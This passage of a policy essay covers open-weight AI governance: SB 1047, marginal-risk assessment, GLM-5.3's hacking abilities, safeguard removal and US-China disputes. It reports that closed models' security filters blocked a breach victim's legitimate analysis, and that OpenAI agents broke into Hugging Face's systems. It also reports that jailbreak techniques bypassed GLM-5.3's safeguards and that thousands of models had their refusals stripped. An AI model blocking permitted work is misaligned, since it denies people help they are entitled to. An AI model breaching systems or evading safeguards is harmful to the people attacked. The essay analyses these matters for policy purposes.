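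The recommendation closely matches the Carnegie points, and the officials had reached it through a public consultation rather than a private meeting. This gives the points some independent support, although Mozilla, Meta and Hugging Face had all submitted comments. The recommendation was also easy to agree with because it didn't require any developer to do anything differently. Two weeks later, in *Innovation & Safety Are Products of Open Source*, Finlay and Surman (2024), the heads of the Partnership on AI and Mozilla, urged the next administration to follow the "recommendations to keep AI open". They mentioned gathering information for future decisions, but not that those decisions might include restrictions.

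### California's SB 1047

In California, legislators were asking who should be responsible when someone misuses a powerful model. Senate Bill 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, addressed "critical harms" such as mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure. The final version, as Kohler (2024) described it in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a threshold of computing power, and to adapted versions whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid critical harms, publish a redacted safety plan, assess each model before using or releasing it, guard against unsafe modifications and hire an outside auditor every year. The state attorney general could have sued developers who failed to comply.

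The bill did not forbid publishing weights, but its standard of care, which was the same for all models, would have been harder to meet for an open one. A developer cannot monitor or recall published weights, so it would have to take nearly all its precautions before release, for instance by testing how easily an outsider could remove the safeguards. Supporters could reply that the extra burden matches the extra risk. Critics feared that a company such as Meta would stop publishing its best models. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported that many start-ups rely on these models because they cannot afford to train their own.

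Some of the criticism overstated what the bill required. The bill required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford warned that nobody would build on a model that its maker might switch off. Legislators had by then limited this duty to models the developer controlled, so it did not cover copies that users had downloaded to their own computers. An industry coalition argued in a letter published by the trade group CCIA (2024) that developers would be liable for "any potential harm" from models others built on theirs, and that this would end the open release of large models. Under the final bill, a developer that had taken reasonable care would have had a defence. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) also criticised opponents for misdescribing the shutdown rule and the range of developers it covered. The worry about liability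 was still reasonable, because no court had yet decided what reasonable care means for someone who publishes weights.

Several of the organisations connected with the Carnegie paper took a position:

| Organisation | Connection to the Carnegie paper | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Deep Ganguli signed | Benefits probably greater than costs, after amendments |
| OpenAI | Jason Kwon gave feedback | Opposed |
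| Meta | Polina Zvyagina signed | Opposed |
| Google | Nicklas Berild Lundblad of Google DeepMind signed | Opposed |
| Mozilla | Deborah Raji, a Mozilla fellow, signed | Sought major changes, then asked the governor to pursue alternatives |
| EleutherAI | Aviya Skowron signed | Sought major changes |
| Hugging Face | Irene Solaiman signed | Sought major changes |

In a letter to Wiener on August 8, before the last major amendments, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) welcomed the bill's plan for a public computing cluster and said they supported effective regulation. Their main objection was to a requirement, then still in the bill, that developers provide "reasonable assurance" against critical harms, including harms from versions that other people had modified. They compared this to asking the maker of a word processor to guarantee that nobody would type a ransom note with it.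 The comparison assumes that a model, like a word processor, would add little to what a wrongdoer can already do, but the bill's supporters feared models that would add a great deal.

The three organisations also cited material from the first Columbia meeting, written to move the debate past two camps, as evidence for their side of a legislative fight. They quoted the meeting's conclusion that openness can help make AI safe and increase competition, but did not mention that its brief had called for mandatory risk assessments of some applications.

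The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Mozilla acknowledged many improvements, but its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), issued as the bill went to Governor Gavin Newsom, objected that a new state board would oversee the computing thresholds without any duty to update them as AI proved safe. The statement asked Newsom to "pursue alternatives" but did not explicitly call for a veto.

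Companies also disagreed about the bill. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom on August 21 that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It liked that the bill required companies to adopt safety plans and be honest about them, and thought that tying liability to the quality of those plans would improve them. It still worried that auditors and the attorney general could interfere before any harm had occurred. Earlier that summer, Meta had complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" (Washington Examiner, *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*).

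OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter signed by Kwon and dated the same day as Anthropic's. Kwon argued that national security was a federal matter and that the trade-offs between open and closed models, which touch on export controls and investment rules, were "best managed by federal authorities". The companies' attitudes to openness were a poor guide to how they would respond to a legal duty. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their leading models closed but disagreed about the bill, and OpenAI took the same side as Meta.

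About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta supported the bill, although three of those four companies opposed it, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). On August 7, Lawrence Lessig of Harvard, one of the Carnegie authors, joined the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell in calling the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation". In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they stressed that developers would assess their own risks and would not need a licence or permission to release a model. Lessig founded Creative Commons, whose licences let authors share their work freely, so it would be hard to call him an enemy of openness. The letter predates the final amendments, so he was endorsing a stricter bill than the one Anthropic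 cautiously supported.

Both supporters and opponents of SB 1047 could have quoted the Carnegie paper. Supporters could have cited its call for stricter testing of more capable models and for developers to explain their decisions, while opponents could have cited its finding that no major open release had clearly been a mistake and its warnings that the tests were immature. The paper could not settle their dispute because the group had agreed on what developers should consider, but not on whether the law should require this or who should pay if developers got it wrong.

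Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used, so a large model would face strict rules even for basic tasks. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe and accepted that California might have to act alone, but he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

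Mozilla and Meta got the result they wanted, but Newsom did not mention open models or endorse their argument that the bill would harm open development. He objected that small models can be as dangerous as large ones, but a law that regulates by danger rather than size might reach many more open releases than SB 1047 would have. His emphasis on how people use a system is closer to the Columbia brief, which had also favoured rules for applications.

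After the veto, Newsom set up a working group to study the most advanced models and their risks. Its three leaders were Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, had signed the Bellagio paper.

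## Which questions stayed contested, and how have they been fought over since?

Bateman and colleagues sorted their 17 open questions into five groups. Four questions concern benefits and risks: how much it matters whether weights are public, whether people should agree on one classification of harms and benefits, how to study diffuse effects such as accidents or a gradual loss of human agency, and how rules can keep up with a fast-changing industry. Four concern evidence: what tests policymakers need, what better tests would achieve, how well anyone monitors models after release, and how much testing governments should do themselves. Three concern danger thresholds: whether companies' early thresholds work, whether to express them in numbers or words, and what precautions exist besides holding a model back. Three concern domestic rules: how to divide responsibility between companies and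 government, which gaps in the existing patchwork matter most, and how to involve both experts and the public. The last three are international: what countries should govern together, how to get past rivalry and paralysis, and how rich countries should deal with poorer ones.

Much of this was hypothetical in 2024. By September 2026, most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*), and they were only months behind the best closed models at hacking. These developments made four of the disputes urgent.

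### Compared with what?

Daniel Ho's suggestion that people judge a release by its marginal risk became a formal method in March 2024. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), Ho among them, set it out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They adapted it from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat: who might misuse the model, and how.
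2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. List the defences that exist without open models.
4. Gather evidence of what open models add to the risk.
5. Work out how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

To assess the risk from fraudulent emails, an analyst would ask how many convincing ones criminals already write unaided, how many spam filters catch, and whether a model changes either number. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that existing research was too limited to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. When they tried the method themselves, they judged the added risk low for automated discovery of software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Two of them, Peter Henderson and Aviya Skowron, also signed the Carnegie paper.

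Steps two and three require imagining a world without open models, but developers often make an easier comparison, with the open models that already exist. When Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, published the weights of its Inkling models in July 2026, it mainly asked whether they would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. Its staff ran their own tests, gave four outside organisations early access and fine-tuned the models to bring out the worst they could do. They concluded that a material increase was unlikely. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) calls such a finding "important but not sufficient" and says the company also considered whether Inkling might make harmful abilities easier to use.

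An example with invented numbers shows how much the comparison matters. Suppose 1,000 inexperienced criminals each try to break into a company's network. With only a search engine, 20 succeed. Developers then publish eight open models, one after another, and each makes the attack slightly easier.

| What the criminals use (invented numbers) | Successes per 1,000 attempts | Added since the previous step | Added since web search |
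|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 20 | – | – |
| First open model | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Seventh open model | 90 | 10 | 70 |
| Eighth open model | 100 | 10 | 80 |

The eighth developer can truthfully say that its model adds only 10 successes to the 90 that were already possible. Compared with web search, the same model adds 80 and makes each criminal five times as likely to succeed. A rule that blocked any release adding more than 20 successes to the previous total would have allowed all eight releases.

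Developers have good reason to compare their model with existing open ones, because that comparison measures what their decision changes. If the eighth developer keeps its weights private, the criminals will use the seventh model, and 90 of them will still get in. But every developer in the series can make this argument, so nobody answers for the rise from 20 to 100. Bateman and colleagues thought that the benefits and risks of each new release might shrink if open models kept multiplying, though they called this just one scenario. Total risk can still rise even if each release adds less than the one before.

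The baseline for the comparison also changes quickly. According to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai was the open-weight model with the strongest hacking skills in June 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 then surpassed it, and by mid-September CAISI ranked Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, first. If a developer had held back a model from June to September, the model would have looked safer by comparison without any changes. Comparing a single release with what is already available may be reasonable, but a government setting policy for all releases needs a fixed baseline and some limit on the total added risk.

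### Where is the line, and has a model crossed it?

GLM-5.3 is the hardest test so far of the 2024 consensus. Z.ai, which announced the model in August 2026, trained it to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. In the company's own results, reported by Baptista and Chen, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws in code. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use, scored 83.8 percent. GLM-5.3 was weaker at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4 percent on ExploitBench against 78 percent for Mythos 5.

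On September 29, Anthropic published its own study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Five months earlier, it had announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself, and had given access only to trusted defenders. The study examined whether GLM-5.3 could do the same and how well its safeguards held. According to *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026), GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in tests of building attacks. In simulated misuse, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though they acknowledged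 that defenders could use the model too.

The bypass rates describe the model as Z.ai shipped it, but anyone who holds the weights can also train the refusals away, so even a rate of zero would not have kept the model safe for long. The rates show how little care Z.ai took with its safeguards, but they are much weaker evidence of how much danger it added by publishing the weights. Anthropic also sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3.

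The finding about the model's abilities has better support, because outsiders without that interest reached similar conclusions. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier.

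Z.ai argues in its defence that small security teams need advanced tools as much as large companies do. For example, after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company's staff found that questions about the incident triggered closed models' security filters, so they analysed the attack with an open model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) identified that model as GLM-5.2. Safeguards that cannot tell a victim from an attacker can hinder victims when they urgently need help.

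Z.ai also used precautionary friction, in the Carnegie group's sense. It held back the weights for two weeks of safety checks and gave selected security partners access first. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). But Z.ai admitted that it could not control what others did to the model after release. The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasted these temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about the release, but the newsletter suggested that the threat might not justify the level of alarm.

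In 2024 the Carnegie group said, tentatively, that it lacked compelling evidence that any major company had released an open model that it clearly should not have. That statement covered only earlier models, and GLM-5.3 is a serious candidate for the first such release because it can build working attacks, its safeguards are weak and nobody can recall it. But Kimi K3 was already public, and defenders gained the same abilities. None of these tests measured how many real attacks the model led to or how many flaws defenders fixed with it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described signs of criminal interest in GLM-5.2, not the number of victims. It therefore still seems too strong to say that GLM-5.3 clearly should not have been released. However, the easiest reason for the 2024 verdict, that open models could not do much damage anyway, no longer holds.

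Bateman and colleagues recorded a disagreement that also applies to GLM-5.3. Some people hoped that better tests would show how close a model was to being dangerous, while others expected the threshold for danger to stay in dispute. Testers now largely agree about what GLM-5.3 can do, but people still disagree about whether Z.ai should have published it, and much of that disagreement is over who has to prove what.

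In *Beyond the Binary*, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argued that developers should have to prove safety. They proposed a tiered system in which a model becomes more open only as rigorous assessment shows that the risks are manageable. Developers would share capable models under suitable conditions and restrict or withhold them where there was a credible threat of misuse. Safety institutes and other specialists would define the thresholds, and governments would enforce them and prepare society for misuse. Özcan and colleagues objected that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, and argued that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

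AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues the opposite, that regulators should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Regulators should weigh proven risks against benefits and discount speculative forecasts. The US government's 2024 report on open weights had leaned toward a similar approach.

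Under the tiered system, Z.ai would probably have had to keep GLM-5.3's weights private for longer, since it could not show that its safeguards would survive release. Under the permissive rule, a regulator would have had to show that measures such as faster patching were not enough, and the published tests do not settle that. The tiered system suits harms that are severe and permanent, but a practical weakness is that it is hard to say what evidence could ever show that a very capable model is safe once people are free to retrain it.

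### Can anyone reduce the risk once weights are public?

Near the end of training, developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but further training can undo this. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Stephen Casper of MIT said he had counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had openly modified to remove safeguards. Removing safeguards used to take time and expertise, but in 2026 it became much easier and more popular, according to WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

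Some developers therefore try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin reported that removing the hacking material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The preceding model had scored 33 percent, so filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing a result that makes its product look weaker, but the filtered model was still far more capable at hacking than its predecessor.

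Filtering may work better in fields other than hacking. Much of what a hacker knows is ordinary programming, which a coding model has to learn anyway, whereas growing a dangerous microbe takes specialised knowledge that a developer could leave out with less harm to the model's usefulness. Thinking Machines Lab is interested in filtering for such specialised abilities, but calls this an active research question. Casper said that filtering makes a model roughly ten times as resistant to tampering, but that current techniques withstand at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile retraining. A recent preprint found that no existing method withstands every attack, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026).

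Two of the Carnegie authors, Elizabeth Seger and Henderson, now work on this problem. They co-wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) with Rishi Bommasani, who helped devise the marginal-risk method, and Zico Kolter, who doubted in 2023 that closed models were more secure.

The alternative is to accept that dangerous abilities will spread, and to strengthen society's defences against them. Bateman and colleagues suggested investing in cybersecurity and in protection against biological threats. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview was partly an attempt to strengthen such defences. Fasano and colleagues reported that the defenders who had early access found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

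However, defenders do not have long. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Researchers at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated in July that open models trailed the best closed models in hacking skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten. In that time, defenders have to find each flaw, write a fix and get users to install it, and hospitals and small firms are often slow to install fixes. This head start helps a software company far more than it would help a health ministry preparing for a new disease.

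### Who decides, and across which borders?

Participants in the 2024 meetings mostly discussed how American and European institutions should treat models made by companies within their reach. In July 2026 the argument in Washington was about whether to limit Americans' access to Chinese open models. On July 24 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips people need to run these models, promoted an open letter. In it, 35 companies, including Microsoft, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned the government against excessive restrictions. According to Tech Policy Press, Huang wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity", spread innovation and let countries control their own technology.

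Anthropic did not sign the letter. Under pressure to take a position, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he opposed a ban, which he considered protectionist and ineffective. He was more concerned with limiting chip exports to China, stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models (training their own on the outputs) and requiring stronger safety tests for all models, open and closed. This position is coherent, because a ban on American use would not stop a criminal who already has the weights, whereas chip limits might slow the next model. But Fortune (2026) read the statement as quietly undermining the letter, and Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in measures that would slow its cheapest competitors. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the computer scientist Artzi (2026) complained that self-interest on all sides had taken over the debate and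 that everyone involved was keeping it shallow.

Seger, who had led the case for caution in 2023 and now works at the Tony Blair Institute, took a less partisan line that autumn. She said the clearest argument for open models was preventing a mass concentration of power and treating the technology as a public good, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Mark Surman and Camille François had used much the same argument against licensing in 2023. Seger had already acknowledged large benefits from openness that year, so she may not have changed her mind.

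On November 20 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) that the companies chose these models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to adapt. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that replacing the models later would take years. They wanted the models kept out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

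The House chairs feared what might happen to Americans who depend on a rival country's models, whereas the worry that divided people in 2023, and that Seger and colleagues shared, was what strangers might do with published weights. The difference matters for policy because keeping Chinese models out of government contracts could reduce dependence without making cyberattacks any harder. The chairs also recommended building up American open models, so distrust of Chinese openness has become an argument for more openness at home. Hedlin had made a similar case in September, arguing that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority or leave the field to China.

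It is uncertain how far any one government can enforce rules on open-weight models. Khawam (2026) argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once weights are public, export controls can work only at particular chokepoints. Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* whether a government could implement a ban on open-weight models at all. Beijing has more power than Washington over what Z.ai and Moonshot publish, and it has its own reasons to worry about models that anyone can turn into hacking tools. In July, policy analysts told Shen (2026) that China might soon tighten its rules (*China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*).
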